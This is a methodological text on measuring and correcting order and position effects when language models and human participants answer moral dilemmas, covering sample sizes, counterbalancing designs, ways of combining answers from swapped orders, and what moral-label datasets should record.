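*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*² ≈ 3.92 / *d*²

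where *d* is the order shift as a proportion, so 2 points is 0.02. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives the researcher an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The product 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a two-option answer at an even split, and the 2 is there because both groups contribute random error.

| True order shift | People needed in each order |
|---:|---:|
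| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 20 points | 98 |

Detecting a shift half as large requires four times the sample. If an experiment with 100 people per order found no significant shift, while a model tested 10,000 times showed a significant shift of 2 points, the researcher could not conclude that the order affected only the model. A comparison should therefore give both shifts with their margins of error instead of reporting which were significant.

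An experiment needs fewer people if each person answers several questions. If 980 people each answer 20 dilemmas, with the order drawn separately for each dilemma, there will be about 9,800 answers in each order, roughly enough to detect an average shift of 2 points across the 20 dilemmas. The experiment would need more people if some consistently favoured the first option and others the last, because answers from the same person would not be independent. A single dilemma would have only about 490 answers per order, enough to reliably detect a shift of about 9 points or more.

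A rough measurement of the human effect is enough to compare it with a very large model effect. If 100 people answered the 18 dilemmas for which Haiku 4.5 had a shift of −33 points, they would give about 900 answers in each order, and the margin of error for their average shift would be about 5 points. That would be enough to show whether their shift was anywhere near as large as Haiku 4.5's, but not whether it was 2 points or zero.

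### A fair experiment

In a fair experiment, people and models would read the same dilemmas, instructions and pairs of options. The researcher could randomly choose which option comes first and print the two on separate lines without letters, so that neither group could favour a particular letter. People would answer by selecting a line on a screen and models by repeating its text, so the way they respond would still differ slightly.

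A second version could label the options A and B and vary each option's letter independently of its position. This would show whether the letters affect people's choices.

The choice of dilemmas matters as much as the format. New dilemmas are better than published ones, which may be in a model's training data. A small trial with both groups could then show which dilemmas are closely balanced for people, for the models, for both or for neither. If the study used only dilemmas that divide people, a model could appear unaffected by order simply because it strongly favoured one option in most of them.

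People would probably answer several dilemmas in a row, and an earlier judgment could affect a later one. If the models answered each dilemma in a separate request, only the people would be affected in this way. The researcher could instead give each model the whole questionnaire in one conversation, with the dilemmas in the same random sequences that people get. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that can randomise or reverse the order of both the questions and the answer options, and can replace the option letters with numbers or other labels.

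People and models should both be allowed to decline. If only the model can decline, the order of the options may change how often it answers, as it did for o3-mini in the footbridge dilemma. Leaving out the refusals would then compare all of the people's responses with only some of the model's. The researcher should report the share of refusals in each order and calculate the order shift with and without the refusals.

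Some participants could answer the same dilemmas again a few weeks later. Half would see the original order and half the reversed one, so the researcher could compare how often answers change when the order is reversed with how often they change anyway. Models could answer the same two sets of questions in separate requests on the same day. This retest would be poor at detecting a small, uniform shift, but it could reveal whether some people consistently favour the top of the list and others the bottom.

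The main result would be the difference between the average human shift and each model's average shift, with every dilemma counting equally. Listing the models separately would keep opposite shifts in other models from canceling out a large effect in one. The researcher could also calculate the human shift by age and education, because a model may resemble one group of people more closely than another.

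## Counterbalancing and combining answers from swapped orders

A bias towards the first or last option distorts the results less if every option benefits from it equally. To achieve this, researchers vary the order, either between respondents or between repeats of the same question, and then combine the answers. The result can depend heavily on how they combine them. From the same pair of answers to the wedding question, one common rule gives 55% support for honesty and another gives 73%.

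### Ways to vary the order

Asking each question once, in a random order, requires the fewest responses. Asking every question in both orders requires twice as many. With more than two options, the researcher can rotate the list until each option has appeared in each position once, or use every possible order. A question with *k* options has *k* rotations and *k*! possible orders, where *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1.

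| Procedure | Versions with 2 options | With 4 options | With 10 options | What it balances |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Random order, asked once | 1 | 1 | 1 | Positions over the whole set, approximately |
| Cyclic rotation | 2 | 4 | 10 | Positions within each question |
| All permutations | 2 | 24 | 3,628,800 | Positions and neighbours within each question |

With two options, the last two procedures both consist of asking the question in both orders. Balancing the letters separately from the positions takes four versions of a two-option question. Reordering the options does not remove verdict attachment, which depends on what the researcher asks.

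A random order suits a survey in which many people each answer once, because the aim is usually a percentage for the group. It works less well for labelling individual dilemmas. Suppose a model always picks the first option. Over thousands of dilemmas in random order, its apparent support for honesty will be close to 50%, but each label only records which option came first. With 20 dilemmas, even the total is unreliable, because there is about a one in four chance that the model's apparent support for honesty will be at least 65% or at most 35%.

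A fixed plan such as a Latin square, in which every option takes every position equally often, avoids such accidents. *CCD-Bench* (2025) used one to give 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten possible answers, each representing a different cultural region. Position had little influence overall. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was below 0.09 for all ten regions. The paper credits the Latin square for this, but a Latin square can only stop a model's sensitivity to order from consistently favouring one region, not reduce the sensitivity itself. Some sensitivity was still visible, as models made 15.5% of their Eastern European choices when that answer was listed first, where 10% would be expected if position had no effect. The figures also pool all 17 models, so opposite position preferences may have cancelled out.

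### What rotation leaves unbalanced

Rotating the options puts each one in every position equally often, but it doesn't balance which options are next to each other. Four options W, X, Y and Z have the rotations WXYZ, XYZW, YZWX and ZWXY. X comes directly after W in three of them, and W is never next to Y. If W is an extreme option that makes whatever follows it look reasonable, X will benefit in most versions.

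A researcher can balance both the positions of four options and their neighbors without using all 24 orders. In the set WXZY, XYWZ, YZXW and ZWYX, each option takes each position once and comes directly before each of the others once. This takes four orders, the same number as rotation.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, measured how much rotation helps with tasks such as sorting bank customers' requests into 20 categories. They tested 11 open models and counted how often reversing the list changed the answer. On two tasks with 20 options, averaging over all the rotations reduced this flip rate from 33% to 14% and from 33% to 18%. The remaining flips show that the order still mattered after every option had been in every position. On a task with two options, the rate fell from 18% to zero, but this was guaranteed because the average includes the same two orders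 whether or not the list is reversed. Accuracy on that task hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest putting the options in alphabetical order before rotating them, so that the same options produce the same set of prompts whatever order a user lists them in. This would make the flip rate zero with any number of options. However, each option would always have the same neighbours, so any advantage it gained from them would become permanent instead of disappearing.

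Rotation also takes many runs when there are many options. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number by stopping once the leading option was far enough ahead. For one model, this used about 11 of 18 rotations on one task and 9 of 20 on another, and the early decision very probably matched the full one at least 99% of the time. For another model, the method could not guarantee that level of agreement on either task. Most moral dilemmas have only two to four options, so stopping early would save few rotations.

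### When people see both orders

People who answer in both orders may repeat their first answer from memory, which hides part of any order effect. In the earlier example, 70% chose honesty when they read it first and 56% when they read it last, an order shift of 14 points. Suppose that everyone answers both versions, half starting with each, and that half of each group repeat their first answer.

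| Group | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honesty first, then last | 70% | 63% |
| Honesty last, then first | 56% | 63% |

The average is 66.5% with honesty first and 59.5% with honesty last, so the measured shift is only 7 points. The balanced estimate of 63% is still correct, and so is the shift measured from the first answers alone. A researcher who asks people twice should randomise which version comes first and report the first answers separately.

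A model may also repeat its first answer if both versions appear in the same conversation, where that answer is still visible.

### Repeating the question or swapping the options

A researcher who collects several answers per dilemma can repeat one order or divide the answers between both. Didenko and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of the two methods at equal cost, in which swapping raised GPT-4's agreement with the reference verdicts from 60.9% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%. These gains are modest, but swapping can also reveal an order effect, which repeating one order can't do with any number of answers.

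The main test by Didenko and colleagues shows the risk of using only one order. They gave 20 models 225 short scenarios about cultural values, at least 30 times each, always with the options in the same order. They also used a setting at which models nearly always repeat themselves, so the extra answers added little information. The score for each scenario is the share of answers at one end of a scale, such as secular rather than sacred. The option at that end came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model that always picked the second option, regardless of its content, would therefore have scored about 91% on these scenarios. A pilot in both orders had found no substantial effect, but the surviving records do not include the number of models or scenarios tested. The team now plans to repeat part of the main test in both orders. Asking 15 times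 in each order would have taken no more queries than asking 30 times in one.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also held the number of answers constant. It asked models to grade texts by choosing from a list of five scores, and compared balanced orders of that list with a single fixed order. The average grades from the balanced orders matched human grades detectably better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never did worse. The improvement came from the models with the strongest position effects, and balancing made no clear difference for the others.

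### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The most common way to combine answers from two orders is to average the probabilities. The alternative is to average the log-odds, which express a probability *p* as ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 73% has log-odds of about 1.

Suppose that a model would choose honesty 73% of the time if the order had no influence, and that the first option gets an extra 3 on the log-odds scale. Writing *s* for the stance and *b* for the pull:

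honesty first: *s* + *b* = 1 + 3 = 4, or 98%

honesty last: *s* − *b* = 1 − 3 = −2, or 12%

The two probabilities average 55%. The log-odds average (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, which converts back to 73%. The pull cancels because it is added once and subtracted once. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use this model to separate preferences from position effects in language models that judge other models' replies. Zhang and colleagues prove the same cancellation for rotations of any number of options. If each position adds a fixed amount to an option's score, every option receives the same total over all rotations, so the differences between options are unaffected.

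Averaging the probabilities preserves the direction of a preference but understates its strength. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, near a tie, averaging multiplies the log-odds of the preference by about 1 − *D*², where *D* is the share of the time the model picks the first of two equally good options minus the share of the time it picks the second. With a pull of 3, the model picks the first of two equal options 95% of the time, so *D* is about 0.90 and the factor is about 0.18. In the example, the log-odds fall from 1 to 0.20, close to the predicted 0.18.

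This can distort comparisons between models. If two models are equally committed to honesty but only one is pulled towards the first option, that model will average 55% and the other 73%. Liu and colleagues found this distortion in real judges. After they averaged over both orders, Llama 4 Scout's measured sensitivity to differences in quality was 54% of the value they got by estimating its position effect separately. They did not know the judges' true sensitivity, but in a test on new prompts, the reduction caused by ignoring position closely followed the formula.

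Averaging the log-odds recovers the stance only if the pull toward the first option is additive and equally strong in both orders. Suppose the pull is 3 when honesty comes first but only 1 when the kind lie comes first, perhaps because the honest answer is shorter. The log-odds are then 4 and 0, and their average of 2 converts to 88%, which is 15 points above the actual stance of 73%.

The method can also fail when the figures come from a group of people. In the earlier survey, 14% of respondents took the first option without weighing it, and 65% of the others favoured honesty. Averaging the log-odds of 70% and 56% gives 63%, the same as averaging the percentages. Both results fall short of 65% because the order affected a few people completely and the rest not at all.

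The better average also depends on what the researcher wants to know. If a model advises people who list their options in no particular order, it will recommend honesty 55% of the time, so the average probability is the correct figure. The 73% is an estimate of what the model would do without the pull, a condition that may never occur in practice. A researcher comparing the values of two models would want the second figure, if the assumptions behind it are plausible.

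### Why an average of 50% is ambiguous

Neither average shows how far apart the two answers were:

| Model | Honesty chosen when first | Honesty chosen when last | Average probability | Average log-odds, converted back |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No pull | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Pull of 3 towards the first option | 98% | 12% | 55% | 73% |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | Undefined |

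The last two models have the same average probability, although one is undecided in both orders and the other is certain in both. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, also warns against reading a share of one half as indifference. Liu and colleagues report that a version of DeepSeek-R1 behaved much like the model in the last row. When shown the same two replies in both orders, it picked whichever came first in more than 99% of its judgments.

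Such a model might still have a stance, but it would be hard to measure. With a stance of 1 and a pull of 8, the model would choose an option with probability 99.99% when it is listed first and 0.09% when it is listed second. The log-odds of these exact probabilities average 1. But if a researcher collected 100 answers in each order, there is a 90% chance that the model would pick whichever option came first every time. The estimated log-odds would then be infinite, and the usual remedy of adding half an answer to each count would give a combined estimate of 50%. For a pull this strong, a researcher needs token probabilities or a different question format.

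Collecting more answers in one order than the other can also bias the score. If a researcher collected 20 answers with honesty first and 10 with honesty last, pooling all 30 would give the model with a pull of 3 a score of 69% instead of 55%. The researcher should calculate the percentage within each order and then average the two percentages.

### Votes, agreement and ties

Many datasets need a single label instead of a probability. If the model answers once in each order, a majority vote produces a label only when the two answers agree. A third answer would break a tie, but if the model chooses by position, whichever order was used twice would decide the label.

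A vote over more versions has a similar weakness if the orders are random. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* gave models moral dilemmas with four options in five differently worded prompts, shuffled the options in each prompt, and took the most frequent choice. If the shuffles are independent, there is a 77% chance that at least one of the four options never comes first. The wording changes along with the order, so we can't tell which one caused a split vote.

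Another rule is to keep only the dilemmas on which both orders agree. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) compared this rule with taking a vote over four orders, using a model that had to pick the best of four images. The model gave the same answer in all four orders for 27.5% of the sets. Keeping only those sets roughly doubled its improvement over a random pick, from 0.061 with voting to 0.127, but discarded the other 72.5%.

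The moral dilemmas discarded because the model's answer changes with the order of the options may be the most interesting ones. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found position effects mostly in choices between options that the model valued almost equally, and the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios showed a similar pattern. A dataset that keeps only the stable answers will therefore contain few close calls and make the model look more decisive than it is.

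The treatment of choices decided by position can also change the totals. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) measured how often models prefer text written by a language model. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the choices, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. Leaving those choices out changed the measured preference by 14.5 points on average and by as much as 42.4 points. The paper's main comparison, whether models favour their own text over other models' text, barely changed because position had affected both kinds of text about equally.

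Recording a tie when the two orders produce different answers keeps the dilemma in the dataset. In the earlier set of 100 dilemmas, the respondent chose X in both orders for 45, chose Y in both for 33, and changed their answer with the order for 22. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option gives X 56%, the same as averaging. Dropping the ties gives X 45 out of 78, or 58%. Reporting 45% for X, 33% for Y and 22% unstable is more informative than either figure.

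*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) follows this last approach for judgments of research ideas. It combines the two verdicts on each pair into one outcome and lists the pairs whose verdict depended on the order, which an average would hide. It also counts each pair once when calculating uncertainty, because treating the two orders as independent observations would make the sample look twice as large as it is. But a tie between the two orders can still mean either that the model has no preference or that its preference is weaker than its bias towards a position.

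### Estimating and removing a label preference

Researchers can also try to correct a single answer instead of asking again. They estimate how much a model favours each label over many questions, then divide this preference out of its answer to each one. Zhang and colleagues use the formula

corrected probability ∝ original probability / (label preference)^α

where α sets how much of the preference to remove, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. They chose 0.75 after testing several values on questions with known answers.

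In the earlier example of a model with a 60% to 40% preference for the letter A, honesty got 77.8% as option A, but would have got 70% based on its content alone. With α = 1, the correction divides 77.8 by 60 and 22.2 by 40, which gives 1.30 and 0.56. Rescaling these to total 100% returns honesty to 70%.

The estimate of the label preference can easily be wrong in a moral dataset. Suppose the honest option is always A, and the model gives it an average of 80% because it values honesty. The method would treat the 80% as a preference for the letter A. It would then correct an 80% for honesty in a single dilemma to 50%, which would erase the model's actual stance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction lowers accuracy when the answers to a set of questions are very unevenly distributed. Researchers can prevent this by varying which option is A across dilemmas, so a label correction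 still requires some counterbalancing.

A correction based on one set of labels might not remove a preference for a position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) replaced the letters A to D with Cyrillic letters and with numbers in legal exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of the four options 9.2% of the time with the original letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with numbers, far below the 25% expected by chance. It evidently avoided the first position for reasons that had little to do with the letter A.

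The method also requires the probabilities of the labels, which companies do not provide for every model. Didenko and colleagues point out that when only the text of the answer is available, the practical remedy is to ask again in a different order.

### A moral ranking that appears only after pooling

Averaging can also create a pattern that none of the original answers had. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. For example, a model might compare a boy throwing rocks at cows with a former US general saying publicly that he would never buy an American product. Each act violated one of seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. They paired each principle with every other, making 21 pairs, and presented each pair at six levels of severity and in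 both orders. Each model therefore made 12 sets of 21 choices.

The researchers checked whether the choices in a set fitted any ranking of the seven principles. For example, if a model judges cruelty worse than betrayal and betrayal worse than cheating, it should also judge cruelty worse than cheating. If it judges cheating worse than cruelty instead, no ranking fits its choices. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so chance variation between repeats could not affect the results.

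A ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets. Wasson and colleagues then compared the two orders for each of the five models at each level of severity, making 30 comparisons. In 26 of them, reversing the order produced a different ranking or different violations of the ranking test. In 8, it changed whether any ranking fitted. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders at three of the six levels. In one of Grok's sets, reversing the order moved physically harming someone from the worst violation to the second least serious.

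After the researchers averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, four of the five models had a ranking. The four rankings were very similar, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averaged probabilities matched none of the rankings from their individual sets.

A hypothetical model shows how this can happen:

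| Judgment | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cruelty is worse than betrayal | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Betrayal is worse than cheating | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cruelty is worse than cheating | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the original order, the model judges cruelty worse than betrayal, betrayal worse than cheating, and cheating worse than cruelty. These judgments form a circle, and reversing the order of the options reverses all three. Yet averaging the results from the two orders gives a consistent ranking, with cruelty worst and cheating least bad. Averaging can also turn two consistent rankings into a circle, as an example from Wasson and colleagues shows.

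They call the pooled ranking an artifact, which may be too strong. A model's tendency to choose the option in one position could hide a weak but real ranking in each order, and averaging the two orders would then reveal it. A researcher could test this by calculating the ranking from three levels of severity and checking whether it predicts the choices at the other three.

It is also unclear how much of the pattern comes from combining the orders, because the researchers averaged over the six levels of severity at the same time. The acts may have contributed too, since people rated the physical harm as more serious than the disloyalty at every level. A ranking of seven principles can change when a single pair out of 21 crosses 50%, so the 26 out of 30 is not a flip rate, and most of the individual choices may have stayed the same.

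### A stable average with unstable answers

The Korean study mentioned earlier, *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, shows that an average can hide differences between orders. It used questions about social groups that could not be answered from the text provided, so the correct choice was always "unknown". The model answered 1,402 of these questions in all three rotations. It chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first, 95.4% when it came second, and 95.2% when it came third.

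Asking each question in only one rotation would have misstated the overall rate by 0.21 points, although 7.8% of the questions changed between "unknown" and a definite answer. The rotation differed from question to question, so the effects of position nearly cancelled out in the total. But the label for each of those questions, about 109 in all, would have depended partly on which order was used.

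Even the small variation in the average could change a conclusion. The researcher had decided in advance that the model should choose "unknown" at least 93% of the time. On a larger set of 8,139 questions, ten different random assignments of the rotations gave rates from 92.6% to 93.2%. The model missed the 93% threshold in eight of the assignments and met it in two.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast in comparisons of political statements. Swapping the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, while repeating identical requests changed it in 1.4%. The final scores, which combine many comparisons, correlated at 0.98 between the two orders. Although the flip rates were nearly equal, the model leaned towards the statement listed second in the first study and had almost no overall lean in the other. A correction estimated on one set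 of questions may therefore be wrong for another.

### What a dataset of moral labels should record

A dataset's users may want to combine the answers by a different rule than its creators used. They can do this only if the dataset keeps the answers from each order and records the order in which the options appeared. Liu and colleagues point out that relabelling the preferred reply as A would erase the information needed to estimate a position effect.

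For the model with a pull of 3, a record of the wedding question could look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Every version asked | The full text with honesty first as A, and with honesty last as B |
| Raw answers, honesty first | 98 honesty, 2 kind lie, 0 refusals |
| Raw answers, honesty last | 12 honesty, 88 kind lie, 0 refusals |
| Flip rate between the orders | 86% |
| Changes between repeats in the same order | 13% on average |
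| Combining rule and result | Average of the two percentages, 55% honesty |
| Model and settings | Exact version, date, reasoning setting and sampling temperature |

The flip rate here is the chance that two answers from opposite orders disagree, 0.98 × 0.88 + 0.02 × 0.12. With only one answer per order, the record would show only whether the choice changed, and the dataset would report the flip rate over all its dilemmas. If the makers drop unstable dilemmas, they should publish those too, with the raw answers. A dataset that stored only "55% honesty" would not distinguish this model from one that chooses honesty 55% of the time in either order.
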